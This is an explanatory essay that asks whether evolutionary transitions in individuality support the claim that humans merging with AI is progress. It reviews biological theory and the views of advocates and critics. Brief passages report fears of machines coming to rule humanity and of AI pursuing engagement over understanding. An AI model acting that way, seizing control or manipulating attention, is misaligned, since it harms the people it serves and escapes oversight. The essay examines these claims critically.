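# Do the major evolutionary transitions support the claim that human-AI merger is progress?

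## What is a major transition in individuality?

In an evolutionary transition in individuality, living things that once reproduced on their own become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. The cells of an animal descend from ancestors that lived singly. Mitochondria, the structures inside those cells that supply their energy, descend from free-living bacteria, and a honeybee worker descends from solitary insects whose females each raised their own young. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, made such events a single subject. Some writers have since described a merger of humans with artificial intelligence (AI) as the next transition in the series, and therefore as progress. Judging that claim requires knowing what counts as a transition, and biologists disagree about that.

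### Natural selection at several levels

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that natural selection requires, which Clarke (2014) restates in *Origins of evolutionary transitions* for any population of living things. The members must differ in some trait. Those differences must go along with differences in fitness, roughly the number of offspring a member leaves. Fitness must also be heritable, so that the offspring of successful members tend to succeed too. Any population that meets these conditions can evolve by natural selection, whether its members are organisms or something smaller or larger.

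A honeybee colony meets the conditions at several levels. Whole colonies differ, for instance in how much honey they store. A colony that survives the winter can send out a swarm, and the two resulting colonies carry the same family of genes, so a trait that helps colonies to survive and swarm will spread among colonies. The bees within a colony differ too. Workers never mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which in bees develop into males. A worker with a heritable tendency to lay would leave more sons than her sisters, and the tendency could spread even if it harmed the colony. Within a single body, a mutant cell that divides faster than its neighbours will leave more descendants, which is how cancers grow in animals generally. Genes also compete, and in some species certain genes get into more than the expected half of the eggs or sperm, a process called meiotic drive.

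The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls any population that meets Lewontin's conditions a "Darwinian population", and a member of one is a Darwinian individual. As Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, points out, individuality in this sense comes in degrees and can exist at more than one level at once. A honeybee hive, for example, is a better candidate for an individual in its own right than a bumblebee nest, because selection among bumblebee workers has much more variation in reproduction to act on. According to Bourke (2019), in *Inclusive fitness and the major transitions in evolution*, each ovary of a honeybee queen has 150 to 180 egg-producing tubes, while each ovary of a worker has 2 to 12, and only about one worker in ten thousand lays eggs. In bumblebees, both queens and workers have four tubes per ovary, and up to 45% of workers lay. Birch (2012), in *Collective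 Action in the Fraternal Transitions*, describes workers, and the cells of a body, as Darwinian individuals in a minimal sense. They can still be counted and still do something like reproducing, but they cannot live for long outside the larger unit.

### The two criteria of 1995

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry gave two marks of a major transition. One is a change in how organisms store and pass on information, as when DNA replaced RNA as the genetic material. The other is that things that could replicate on their own before the transition "can replicate only as part of a larger whole" after it. Mitochondria fit the second mark well, since they now multiply only inside cells.

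In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a paper with the same main title as the book, the philosopher Samir Okasha argues for keeping only the second criterion. The table gives the 1995 list of eight transitions, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* also sets out, and shows which of them meet that criterion.

| Before | After | Does Okasha keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Groups of molecules in compartments | Yes |
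| Independent replicators | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme (the genetic code) | No |
| Simple cells without a nucleus (prokaryotes) | Complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes) | Yes |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | No |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi | Yes |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with castes that do not reproduce | Yes |
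| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

The biologist David Queller criticised this mixture in his 1997 review of the book, which he thought was really two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, calls the combination "a feature rather than a bug". He argues that a unit of evolution has two basic properties, how it multiplies and how it inherits, and that major transitions have changed both. Changes in the two also tend to occur together. A body with specialised tissues needs a way for liver cells to produce more liver cells even though every cell carries the same DNA, and an insect colony needs signals before it can work as a unit. Szathmáry's revised list drops sex as a separate entry, adds the origin of plastids (the bodies in plant cells that carry out photosynthesis), and keeps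 language.

### Why later authors narrowed the subject

Most later authors have preferred the narrower subject, which the biologist Richard Michod named "evolutionary transitions in individuality" to distinguish it from the wider class. Okasha gives three reasons for the restriction. It avoids the unclear question of what counts as a new way of transmitting information. It picks out events that are objectively similar, whereas the longer list can look like a collection of whatever an author finds important. And it offers the best hope of a general theory, because such a theory needs cases with something in common to explain.

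Herron makes the same case by analogy with Pluto, which astronomers stopped classing as a planet in 2006 because the old definition would have let in many bodies that had formed in a different way. On this view, importance is a poor test because biologists disagree about how to measure it, and nobody can yet measure it for recent events. Herron compared eight versions of the list, from 1974 onwards, and found that only the complex cell, the multicellular body and the insect colony appear in all of them. Language appears in three versions and the genetic code in two.

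The narrow definition excludes some very consequential events, including the origins of language, sex and the genetic code, the oxygenation of the atmosphere, the first nervous systems and the origin of flight. The philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell regard this as a serious loss for anyone who wants to understand the large-scale history of life. Herron replies that evolutionary theory already covers those events, and that one should define a transition before studying its consequences. The narrow definition also includes cases that older lists neglected, such as colonial sea animals like the Portuguese man o' war. The choice of definition matters a good deal for the argument about AI, because a technology that changes how people store and pass on information might meet the first of the 1995 criteria without creating a new individual.

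Clarke defines the narrow test by the level at which heritable differences in fitness occur. At the start of a transition, they occur only among the small units, and by the end, only among the collectives made up of those former units. Clarke calls this an idealisation, since nearly every real organism has some competition left among its parts, and many living things are stable between these two states.

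West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions that are easier to apply. The parts must depend on one another, so that they can no longer reproduce outside the group, and the group must have so little internal conflict that one can treat it as a single organism. Either condition can hold without the other. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed if the workers disappear. In *Melipona* bees, queens and workers need each other, but between 5% and 14% of the young compete to become queens, most of them unsuccessfully. West and colleagues count neither as a completed transition. They also exclude human societies, which Szathmáry includes.

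They also caution that dependence alone does not make an organism. A male lion cannot reproduce without a lioness or live without zebras, and the zebras need grass, but nobody thinks that lions, zebras and grass make up one organism. Dependence counts only among the members of a defined group, and even there it is only half of the test.

Physical union does not guarantee a new individual either. In some deep-sea anglerfish the male, who may be half a million times smaller than the female, permanently fuses with her and shrinks to little more than a gonad. Herron concludes that such a pair is a poor candidate for a new individual. The female often carries several males, but each male would leave more offspring if he were the only one, so their reproductive interests still diverge.

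"Interests", "conflict" and "policing" are shorthand here. In this literature, a part's interest is whatever increases the number of copies of its genes in later generations, so cells and bacteria can have interests in this sense without wanting anything.

### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

Queller's review also introduced a distinction that nearly everyone in the field has adopted. Fraternal transitions unite relatives of one kind, such as the cells of a body or the bees of a hive. The first advantage usually comes from numbers, because a clump of cells is harder to eat than a single cell. The parts specialise later, and some can give up reproduction altogether. Egalitarian transitions unite unlike partners, as when an archaeon (one of a group of simple cells distinct from bacteria) and a bacterium together gave rise to the complex cell. The advantage here is that each partner can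 do something the other cannot, and both go on reproducing within the union.

The two kinds need different explanations. For relatives, the main tool is a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. An act that costs the actor C offspring and gives another individual B extra offspring will spread if

rB > C,

where r is the relatedness between them, a measure of how far they share genes by descent. Between clones r is 1, so a cell in a young body passes on the same genes whether it divides for itself or helps its neighbour to do so. Between full siblings r is on average 1/2, the same as between parent and child. If a colony's founding queen has only one mate in her life, a daughter who stays to help therefore gains as much from an extra sibling as from an offspring of her own, and even a small advantage in efficiency will favour helping.

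Hamilton's rule cannot explain in this way why an archaeon and a bacterium should cooperate, because they are not kin. Szathmáry's explanation for egalitarian transitions is that reproduction is fair, so neither partner can multiply at the other's expense. This part of the theory is much less developed, and West and colleagues note that biologists lack a formal account of the conditions that would remove conflict between partners of different species.

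### From group to individual

Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, divides a transition into three overlapping stages. First, a social group forms. Then the group stays stable, mainly because conflict among its members is limited. Finally, its members specialise and come to depend on one another, until the group is itself an individual. Volvocine algae, a group of freshwater green algae, provide an example of specialisation. In some species every cell does the same work, while in others many small cells beat their flagella to keep the colony afloat and a few large cells reproduce.

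The way a group forms largely determines whether it can become a new individual. In slime moulds, cells that have been living separately gather when food runs out and build a stalk that scatters spores. Because the cells may come from different lineages, some can become spores while leaving unrelated cells to form the stalk. West and colleagues report that groups formed this way have never given rise to a body whose cells cannot live apart. Such bodies have evolved only where daughter cells stayed attached after division, so that the whole group was a clone.

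Four means of aligning the parts' interests recur in the work of Clarke, of West and colleagues, and of Szathmáry:

- Relatedness: parts that share their genes gain from one another's reproduction.
- Single-cell bottlenecks: a body that starts from one cell starts with no rival cell lines inside it.
- Shared transmission: a bacterium that passes only from a host to the host's offspring multiplies only if the host does.
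- Policing: some parts stop others from reproducing at the group's expense.

Honeybee workers police one another by destroying eggs that other workers have laid. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker's relatedness to a son of the queen is 0.25, while her relatedness to a full sister's son is 0.375. If all the workers were full sisters, each would gain more from her sisters' sons than from the queen's. But a honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters, and a worker's relatedness to a half-sister's son is only 0.125. Workers therefore do better by raising the queen's sons. They destroy other workers' eggs efficiently enough that a worker has little to gain from laying.

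Biologists disagree about how much such conflict matters at the start of a transition. In a recent book that Bourke reviews, J. J. Boomsma argues that it played almost no part in the origin of bodies or insect colonies, because both began with a founding pair committed for life and so had no conflict to suppress. On this account, policing evolved later, as colonies became more elaborate. Bourke accepts this for bodies, which begin as clones, but not for colonies, where a daughter and her siblings could have had different interests from the beginning over who should replace a dead queen.

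### Complexity, hierarchy, direction and progress

People who write about transitions often confuse complexity with hierarchy. In biology, complexity usually means how many different parts a thing has and how they work together. It can rise without a transition, as when an animal lineage evolves new kinds of cell. Hierarchy, a narrower term, is the number of levels of former individuals nested inside one another, such as bacteria within cells, cells within bodies, and bodies within colonies. A transition adds a level of hierarchy by definition. Tissues and organs do not add one, as Okasha explains, because they arose by specialisation inside existing bodies and never lived independently.

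The greatest number of levels found in any organism has risen since life began, but this alone does not show that evolution tends to add levels. The first living things were at the lowest possible level, so undirected change could have moved some of their descendants to higher ones. Szathmáry suggests treating such diffusion as the null hypothesis. Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, stresses that simpler and more complex forms live side by side after a transition, so new levels do not displace old ones.

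Progress is change for the better by some stated standard, and none of the other three words supplies that standard. Okasha notes that biologists long ago gave up the idea that evolution makes organisms better in this sense. O'Malley and Powell suspect that the idea survives in the transitions framework, as a ladder from microbes to man. Herron answers that most transitions did not lead to humans, and that humans are not at the top even if we rank organisms by their number of nested levels. The highest-ranked would include groves of quaking aspen, insect colonies, and certain single-celled algae that contain other algae, which in turn contain others.

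## Who argues that merging with AI is progress, and how does the argument run?

Most people who present a merger with AI as the next step in evolution are entrepreneurs, futurists or essayists, and few are biologists. They make three kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph: that a merger will happen, that people should merge with AI to survive the arrival of systems far more capable than they are, and that a merger would be good in itself or a higher stage than the present one. Only the last claim is about progress, since someone can expect a merger and dread it, or recommend it only to avoid something worse.

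### Four meanings of "merger"

The word "merger" covers four different things in these writings:

- Heavy use: people consult AI constantly for work, information or company.
- Dependence: people can no longer manage some part of their lives without it.
- Physical coupling: a device connects a person's brain to a machine.
- A reproducing unit: humans and AI reproduce together, and natural selection acts on the combination.

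Only a reproducing unit would be an evolutionary transition in individuality, and the other three can exist without such a unit. A woman with a brain implant, for example, does not pass the implant on to her children.

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, shifts from one meaning of "merge" to another. He writes that "the merge has already started", and his evidence is that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. These are examples of heavy use. He adds that he found himself becoming addicted to the internet, which is closer to dependence. He then lists forms the merge could take, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and predicts that humans will be the first species "to design our own descendants". That prediction is about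 reproduction, though Altman does not say whether the descendants would be humans, machines or some combination. The fact that people cannot put down their phones supports the claim that a merge has started in the sense of heavy use or dependence, but it gives no reason to expect a new kind of individual.

Critics of the idea use the word "merge" just as loosely. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an article in *The Nation*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) applies it both to students who let chatbots write their essays and to people who would upload their minds to a computer. When Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used a chatbot to produce an entire assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. Torres describes students who use chatbots this way as "merging" with AI because losing access to it might feel to them like a reversible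 form of brain damage, but in the terms above this is dependence.

Investors are funding efforts to physically connect humans with AI. Merge Labs launched in January 2026 with $252 million and backing from OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*.

### Forecasts and advice on survival

In his post, Altman predicts that the merge "probably cannot be stopped", because scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics rule them out. He also advises merging, which he calls "probably our best-case scenario". He reasons that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, and that a merge would put humans and AI on one team. Without a merge, he expects humans to start up digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of the evolutionary tree. He does not mention cells, mitochondria or any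 earlier transition, and he does not describe merged people as higher beings.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) points out that people who write about going beyond the human usually describe it as both a struggle for survival and fate. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because advice has no purpose if the outcome is certain. Altman partly avoids this problem by leaving open whether the merge will succeed, and he ends by calling for worldwide coordination.

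Other technologists give similar reasons for brain implants in particular. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Elon Musk presents his company Neuralink's chips as a way for humans to keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go wrong. She also reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligent AI, wants to put off having children until implants can increase their intelligence.

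The most recent case is Vie McCoy, who announced on 4 December 2026 that they had resigned as a researcher at OpenAI to work full-time on what they call "Coevolution". *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reproduces the opening of McCoy's statement, and *Coevolution* (Huffman, 2026) quotes more of it. McCoy thinks machines are more likely to look after people and rule them than to drive them extinct. They call this outcome "p(zoo)", adapting "p(doom)", which AI researchers often use for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. McCoy wants developers to control the pace of progress in the most advanced models, and people to use technology that acts on the brain to become more intelligent before they let AI systems improve themselves. "We must grow together," McCoy writes. Despite the evolutionary name, the passages Huffman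 quotes concern who will hold power and do not appeal to earlier transitions or to any direction in evolution.

An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional starts from a similar worry. Its author finds it hard to see how humans will keep a collective grasp on the world without several technological breakthroughs, including an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", and infers that the next stage of human evolution may be near. "Stage" suggests a sequence with a direction, but the reason for wanting the fusion is still that people might otherwise lose control.

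### Claims that merger would be higher or better

The idea that evolution is heading towards a union of minds is older than AI. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, set it out in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, the year he died. He held that matter has organised itself into ever more complex forms, from atoms to molecules, cells, animals and people, and that consciousness has risen along with complexity. In his view, human thought now forms a layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. He expected it to draw together until it reached a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with God. In a 1947 essay, he counted the first electronic computers among the things helping this layer to form.

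Teilhard wrote forty years before the theory of major transitions, and he was writing more about the union of people with one another than with machines. But he did claim that the process is good, because it leads to God. He also denied that people would dissolve in the union, since in his view true union makes those who join it more distinct.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who joined Google in 2012, gives a version of the argument that specifies the technology. *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024) divides the history of the universe into six epochs. Atoms and molecules hold information in the first, DNA in the second, brains in the third, and human technology in the fourth. In the fifth, people join their brains to digital technology, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe. Kurzweil expects tiny devices in the brain to connect its outer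 layers to computers over the internet during the 2030s. He predicts that by 2045 this will have multiplied human intelligence many times over, a point he calls the "singularity".

Kurzweil separates his epochs by where information resides, which resembles the first of the two 1995 criteria, a change in how living things store and pass on information. The epochs are not a series of individuals nested inside one another. An entry in the You On AI Encyclopedia, *The Merger of Biological and Non-Biological Intelligence*, compares his fifth epoch to the origin of the complex cell, but his scheme does not need the comparison. Kurzweil regards the direction as good. In an earlier book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that evolution moves towards greater intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. He also uses the survival argument. Torres quotes him as saying that people who refuse to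 upgrade themselves will not be around for long to influence the debate.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, as quoted by Torres, though digital life might not include people at all. The futurist John Smart does describe a merger. Writing in 2026 for a project on the future of digital life, he says that the long coevolution of people and tools is turning into "a symbiotic fusion with our learning machines". He treats this as development, like the growth of an embryo, and expects the same process on Earth-like planets throughout the universe.

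D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, makes the plainest appeal to the major transitions. In April 2026 he told an audience at the TED conference in Vancouver that people are on the verge of "the next major transition, the merger of humans and AI". Calder McHugh reported the talk in Politico, in an article that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reposted. According to a summary by Recall, a service that condenses videos, Phoenix argued that molecules became cells, cells became bodies and individuals became societies, each time because separate things stopped competing and began to build a new whole. His main example is the mitochondrion, which began as a separate cell that another cell took in. TED titled the talk *Why humans should merge with AI*, and its description quotes his slogan, "eat the AI", which fits that example.

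In McHugh's account, Phoenix also predicts how the merger will occur. A colleague will get a brain chip first, and others will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, then give in because they cannot compete without one. This could happen even if everyone would have preferred that nobody had a chip.

### Symbiogenesis and "teleology"

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, gives the idea a more scientific basis in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). The book argues that life became complex largely through symbiogenesis, in which things that could already replicate combined into larger things that replicate as a whole. One piece of evidence is an experiment with a "soup" of short computer programs, which begin as random strings of symbols. The computer repeatedly picks two strings, joins them end to end, runs the result as a program that can rewrite itself, and separates them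 again. After millions of these interactions, programs that copy themselves appear and take over the soup. Agüera y Arcas interprets this as small pieces of copying code combining into larger ones. He treats AI as another transition of the same general kind, in which people and machines come to depend on each other. In an October 2025 Long Now talk about the book, also called *What is Intelligence?*, he compared this symbiosis to the one that produced mitochondria.

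In September 2026 he helped to organise a two-day working group on the idea at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* (2026) lists the other organisers as James Evans of the University of Chicago, Benjamin Bratton of the University of California, San Diego, and Alice Guan of Google. The participants included biologists, philosophers, computer scientists, social scientists and a historian of science fiction. They considered symbiogenesis as an alternative to the two usual pictures of AI as a master and as a tool. Evans said that under symbiogenesis AI "in some sense becomes part of us". The group plans a position paper, and some members are seeking money to study "centaur" systems that combine human and machine intelligence.

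Evans calls the approach promising and says the aim is to guide technology towards human flourishing. This is a reason to study symbiosis, but not a claim that merger is progress. Google partly funded the meeting and employs two of its four organisers, so a company that benefits from AI adoption has helped shape this line of research.

The institute's article gives two examples of symbiogenesis, the complex cell and "single cells joining together to create multicellular life". The second is a poor guide to AI because animal bodies came from a fraternal transition, in which similar units join. People and AI systems are unlike partners, so only an egalitarian transition could unite them.

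Ryan David Mullins's essay *The Next Evolutionary Individual: Toward a Teleology of Human–AI Integration* (2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. Teleology explains things by the ends they serve. Mullins begins with the major transitions and calls the combination of human and AI "one more turn in this spiral". He argues that two partners become one individual when their goals align, as he thinks happened when the mitochondrion and its host "internalised each other's success criteria". He says the shared goal for people and AI should be human flourishing within limits of energy, attention and time. With that goal, he argues, a higher-level individual could form without erasing the person, who would remain the part that has a body and reproduces.

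Mullins therefore praises only some forms of integration. He warns that AI might pursue engagement rather than understanding, and he relies on the value of flourishing, which he applies to the history of life rather than deriving it from that history. But he treats integration itself as settled and asks only how it should happen. He also promotes his own concept for a personal AI system, "onlife", which the essay presents as a prototype of the right kind of integration.

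### What the biologists ask

Mullins builds on *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, which the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2025. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, they explore whether growing dependence could produce a unit on which selection acts as a whole, using the origin of the complex cell as an illustration.

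Writers on merger cite these biologists more often than any others, but the biologists themselves do not call such a transition progress. The same summary gives their aims as cooperative integration and "maintaining human agency", which implies that a transition could take agency away. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, a press release from Rainey's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, says that the result depends on governance and could be unpredictable and uncontrollable.

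| Who | Main claim about merger | Appeal to the major transitions? |
|---|---|---|
| Teilhard de Chardin | Minds will unite, and this is good because it leads to God | No, he wrote before the theory |
| Kurzweil | It will happen, and it is a higher stage | No, he uses six epochs of his own |
| Altman | It will probably happen, and it is the best hope of avoiding conflict | No |
| McCoy | People need it in order to keep power over their lives | No |
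| Phoenix | It is about to happen, and people should take part | Yes |
| Agüera y Arcas | People and AI are entering a symbiosis | Yes |
| Mullins | It will happen, and it is good if it serves human flourishing | Yes |
| Rainey and Hochberg | It might happen, and people should try to steer it | Yes |

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the full argument from evolution to progress. Assembled from the parts that they do supply, its strongest version runs as follows:

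1. Over its history, life has moved towards larger and more complex individuals.
2. A merger of humans and AI would continue that movement.
3. Continuing that movement is good.
4. So people should welcome the merger.

The first two steps are factual claims. Phoenix supplies both, with his series from molecules to societies and his claim that AI comes next. The third is a bridge premise, a value claim that connects the facts to a conclusion about what people ought to do. Page's phrase "natural and desirable" combines the second and third steps. Teilhard and Kurzweil each give a reason for the third, and the Australian writer John Stewart has argued at length that people should make evolution's direction their own goal. Advocates who omit the third step go straight from describing the past to making a recommendation. When the third step is included, the conclusion follows, provided that the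 merger does no harm that outweighs the good.

The argument also works only if its terms keep the same meaning throughout. Step 1 combines hierarchy ("larger") with complexity, but a merger might continue only one of these trends. If step 1 is about the formation of new individuals, then the merger in step 2 must be a reproducing unit, and neither a chatbot habit nor a brain implant is enough for that. An advocate could instead use the wider 1995 list, under which heavy use of AI might qualify, but would then have to change step 1, because not every entry on that list created a larger individual.

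The variant that rests on survival does without the history of life:

1. AI much more capable than people is coming, and nobody is likely to stop it.
2. People who stay separate from it will probably die out, lose power or fall behind.
3. Merging gives them a better chance of avoiding this than anything else they could do.
4. It is good that people survive and keep some control over their lives.
5. So people should merge with AI.

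This variant is easier to defend because almost everybody accepts its value premise, but its conclusion is weaker. If it succeeds, it shows that merging is the best available response to a danger, and someone could accept that and still wish the danger had never arisen. It does not imply that merged people would be better or higher than people are now.

The argument's supporters disagree about the details. Altman sees the danger as conflict between species, McCoy sees it as permanent rule by machines, and Phoenix predicts competition from better-equipped colleagues. McCoy also doubts the first step, since their proposal depends on developers being able to slow down. The third step compares merging with its alternatives, so anyone who thinks people could control AI from outside, or agree not to build it, has a reason to reject that step.

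### Who would be able to merge?

Torres objects that advocates speak of what "we" will do when only some people would have the choice. If merging means uploading minds to computers, somebody will own the computers, and Torres expects the owners to keep most people out. "The digital afterlife is not for the 99.9 percent," Torres writes. On this account, the rich would merge to survive superintelligent AI and leave everyone else behind. The objection applies to both versions of the argument, because a merger could benefit or save the people who join it while harming the rest.

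Torres bases the prediction on the character of technology billionaires, who live in gated communities, own bunkers and want to go to Mars, and so would hardly share a digital refuge. This makes exclusion plausible but doesn't show how access would work. Phoenix compares brain chips to smartphones, which suggests that nearly everyone would feel obliged to buy one. The two predictions could both be true, because Torres is talking about uploaded minds. Even with wide access, ownership would matter, because a person whose memory ran partly on a company's computers would depend on that company.

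Torres also claims more than Altman wrote. Torres says that, by Altman's own account, machines will enslave and then eliminate the people who do not merge, and that this is his "best-case scenario". Altman applied that phrase to the merge itself, which he described as one team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He did not say how everyone would join that team.

Torres's second objection is that uploading would replace humans with a new species. Uploaded minds would have no bodies and could share memories and personality traits directly, so the boundaries between them would blur until they formed something like a single hive mind. Pacemakers and cochlear implants, by contrast, improve the lives of people who remain human. If Torres is right, the survival argument supports uploading only for someone who is content for humanity to have successors.

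## What did the parts lose when they joined a larger individual, and did they gain?

Phoenix and Agüera y Arcas both offer the mitochondrion as a model for people joining with AI. A mitochondrion cannot live outside its cell, and it has far fewer genes than its free-living relatives. Genes, body cells and insect workers have also lost some or all of their ability to reproduce alone. Biologists can describe these losses in detail, but it is harder for them to tell whether the parts gained, because most of the parts can no longer live alone, which leaves nothing to compare them with.

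### Genes, mitochondria and the nitroplast

On the usual account of early life, genes were separate molecules inside primitive cells, and each made copies at its own rate. Once genes were joined in a chromosome, the cell copied them all together, and no gene could multiply faster than its neighbours. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry argued that, in return, linked genes gained by always being inherited together. When a cell of loose genes divides, one daughter cell may lack a gene that the others need, and all the genes in that daughter then perish. This explanation rests on mathematical models, since no fossil or living organism preserves the event.

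The evidence from mitochondria is better. Their ancestor was an alphaproteobacterium or a close relative of that group, which still has many free-living members. One of them, *Caulobacter crescentus*, has about 3,700 protein-coding genes. Human mitochondrial DNA has 13, along with 24 genes for RNA molecules that help build those 13 proteins. Nobody knows exactly how many genes the ancestor had, but even *Pelagibacter ubique*, which has one of the smallest genomes of any free-living bacterium, has more than a thousand.

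| Bacterium or organelle | Where it lives | Protein-coding genes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| *Caulobacter crescentus* | Free, in fresh water | 3,700 |
| *Pelagibacter ubique* | Free, in the sea | 1,350 |
| Nitroplast | Inside a marine alga | 1,200 |
| *Buchnera* | Inside pea aphids | 570 |
| *Nasuia* | Inside leafhoppers | 137 |
| Mitochondrion | Inside human cells | 13 |

Some of the genes missing from mitochondria disappeared because the host cell already supplied what they had provided. Others moved into the DNA of the cell's nucleus. A mitochondrion still needs more than a thousand kinds of protein, and the cell makes nearly all of them from nuclear genes and sends them in. Many of those nuclear genes came from the host or from other bacteria, so their number doesn't show how many genes moved.

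Moving a gene from the mitochondrion to the nucleus saves the cell energy. A cell can hold hundreds or thousands of copies of its mitochondrial DNA but usually only one or two of its nuclear DNA, so copying a gene in the nucleus takes much less energy. The mitochondrion loses by the move, since it now depends on the cell for one more protein, but the gene loses hardly anything because the cell goes on copying it.

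The nitroplast, an organelle in the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, is much younger than the mitochondrion. Its bacterial ancestor and the alga began their partnership about 100 million years ago, whereas mitochondria are well over a billion years old. In 2024 Tyler Coale and colleagues reported in *Science* that the bacterium had become part of the cell. It converts nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use, which biologists had thought no organelle could do. The nitroplast has lost genes it would need to build sugars from carbon dioxide, and it divides in step with the alga. It also imports proteins encoded in the alga's nucleus, which many biologists treat as the mark of an organelle. It still has about ninety times as many protein-coding genes as a human mitochondrion.

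### Bacteria inside insects

Many insects carry bacteria that mothers pass to their young. Biologists call a lasting association like this a symbiosis, whether or not both sides benefit. The smaller partner is the symbiont, and the larger one is the host. The best-known insect symbiont is *Buchnera*, which entered an ancestor of the aphids about 150 million years ago and now lives in almost all of the 5,000 aphid species. Aphids feed on plant sap, which contains very little of some amino acids that animals need, and *Buchnera* makes those amino acids.

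According to Bennett and Moran's *Heritable symbiosis* (2015), the bacterium *Buchnera* has lost genes of every kind, though it has kept most of those that make amino acids for the aphid. Other insect symbionts have lost even more. Several have fewer than 300 genes and some fewer than 150, the smallest sets in any cellular organism apart from organelles.

The losses build up in stages. Each mother passes on a small sample of nearly identical bacteria, so slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance (genetic drift). The bacteria do not exchange DNA with outsiders, so a line that has lost a gene cannot get it back. The insect then adapts to the failing symbiont, for example by making cell-wall components for it, which lets the symbiont lose even more. In one mealybug, the symbiont *Tremblaya* has lost parts of the machinery every cell uses to make proteins, and apparently relies on a second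 bacterium that lives inside it.

Living in a host does not always have this effect. Bennett and Moran cite an earthworm symbiont that young worms inherit from both parents. This bacterium still picks up DNA from outside, and its genome has not shrunk. Disease-causing bacteria that live only in hosts also lose genes, but far fewer, because hosts do not evolve to keep them alive. The extreme losses occur when a symbiont is isolated and its host compensates for what it loses.

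According to *Parallel evolution of Bacteroidota as long-term endosymbionts of insects*, published in October 2026, most long-term symbionts inside insects face extinction or replacement by a new microbe, and only some become as integrated as organelles. The mitochondrion is therefore unusually successful for a bacterium that moved into another organism.

### Body cells and insect workers

Cells in an animal's body keep nearly all their genes, but only the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, can pass them to the next generation. A liver cell can divide many times, but its descendants die with the body. It also never turns into a nerve cell, and few cells in an adult mammal can change type.

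*Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (McShea, 2023) describes one explanation of why such specialisation helps the whole, from a model by the palaeobiologist Carl Simpson. If a new colony begins as a large random sample of the old one, it will probably include some defective members. A small set of dedicated reproducers lowers that risk and leaves the other members free to specialise in other tasks. Simpson found the expected pattern across thousands of colonial and social species. Coral colonies have no specialised reproducers and almost no division of labour, whereas colonies of bryozoans, small filter-feeding sea animals, have both.

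Another hypothesis is that the slowest-dividing line of cells in an early body became the germ line. Cells collect mutations as they divide, so this line would have stayed the most genetically similar to all the others. The other cells would then have passed on more of their own genes by helping it than by helping any other line. In *Social Revolution*, a review of a book by Bourke, Birch finds this idea promising but extremely tentative. The model behind it assumes that each cell keeps shifting resources towards its closest relatives, however many others already do so.

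Whether a sterile cell has lost its fitness depends on how one counts fitness. Michod holds that the parts transfer their fitness to the whole and have none of their own by the end of a transition. Bourke, following Hamilton, also counts the copies of a part's genes that its relatives pass on. By that measure, a skin cell loses little by leaving reproduction to the germ line. Birch points out that if researchers measure everything accurately, the two methods give the same predictions about what will evolve.

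Insect workers range from partly to completely sterile. Honeybee workers can lay eggs, but fire ant workers have no ovaries, so they cannot reproduce even if their queen dies. A fire ant worker can still walk, feed and defend itself, which makes it much less dependent on its colony than a liver cell is on a body.

### The complexity drain

McShea, a palaeobiologist at Duke University, proposed that parts tend to become simpler as wholes take over their functions. He calls this the complexity drain. A free-living cell needs equipment for finding food, moving, defending itself and reproducing. The single-celled alga *Pedinella*, for example, has two kinds of flagellum (a whip-like thread for swimming), tentacles, food vacuoles, a contractile vacuole, mitochondria, a nucleus and a body for photosynthesis. A skin cell mainly has to stick to its neighbours and shield the animal, while the blood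 brings it food.

McShea (2002), in *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity*, tested the idea by comparing free-living complex cells, called protists, with cells from animals and land plants. He counted the types of organelle-sized parts in each cell, so a thousand mitochondria counted as one type. The animal and plant cells had significantly fewer types than the protists. Some blood cells have no such parts, and the sieve cells that carry sap through a plant have hardly any and depend on companion cells beside them.

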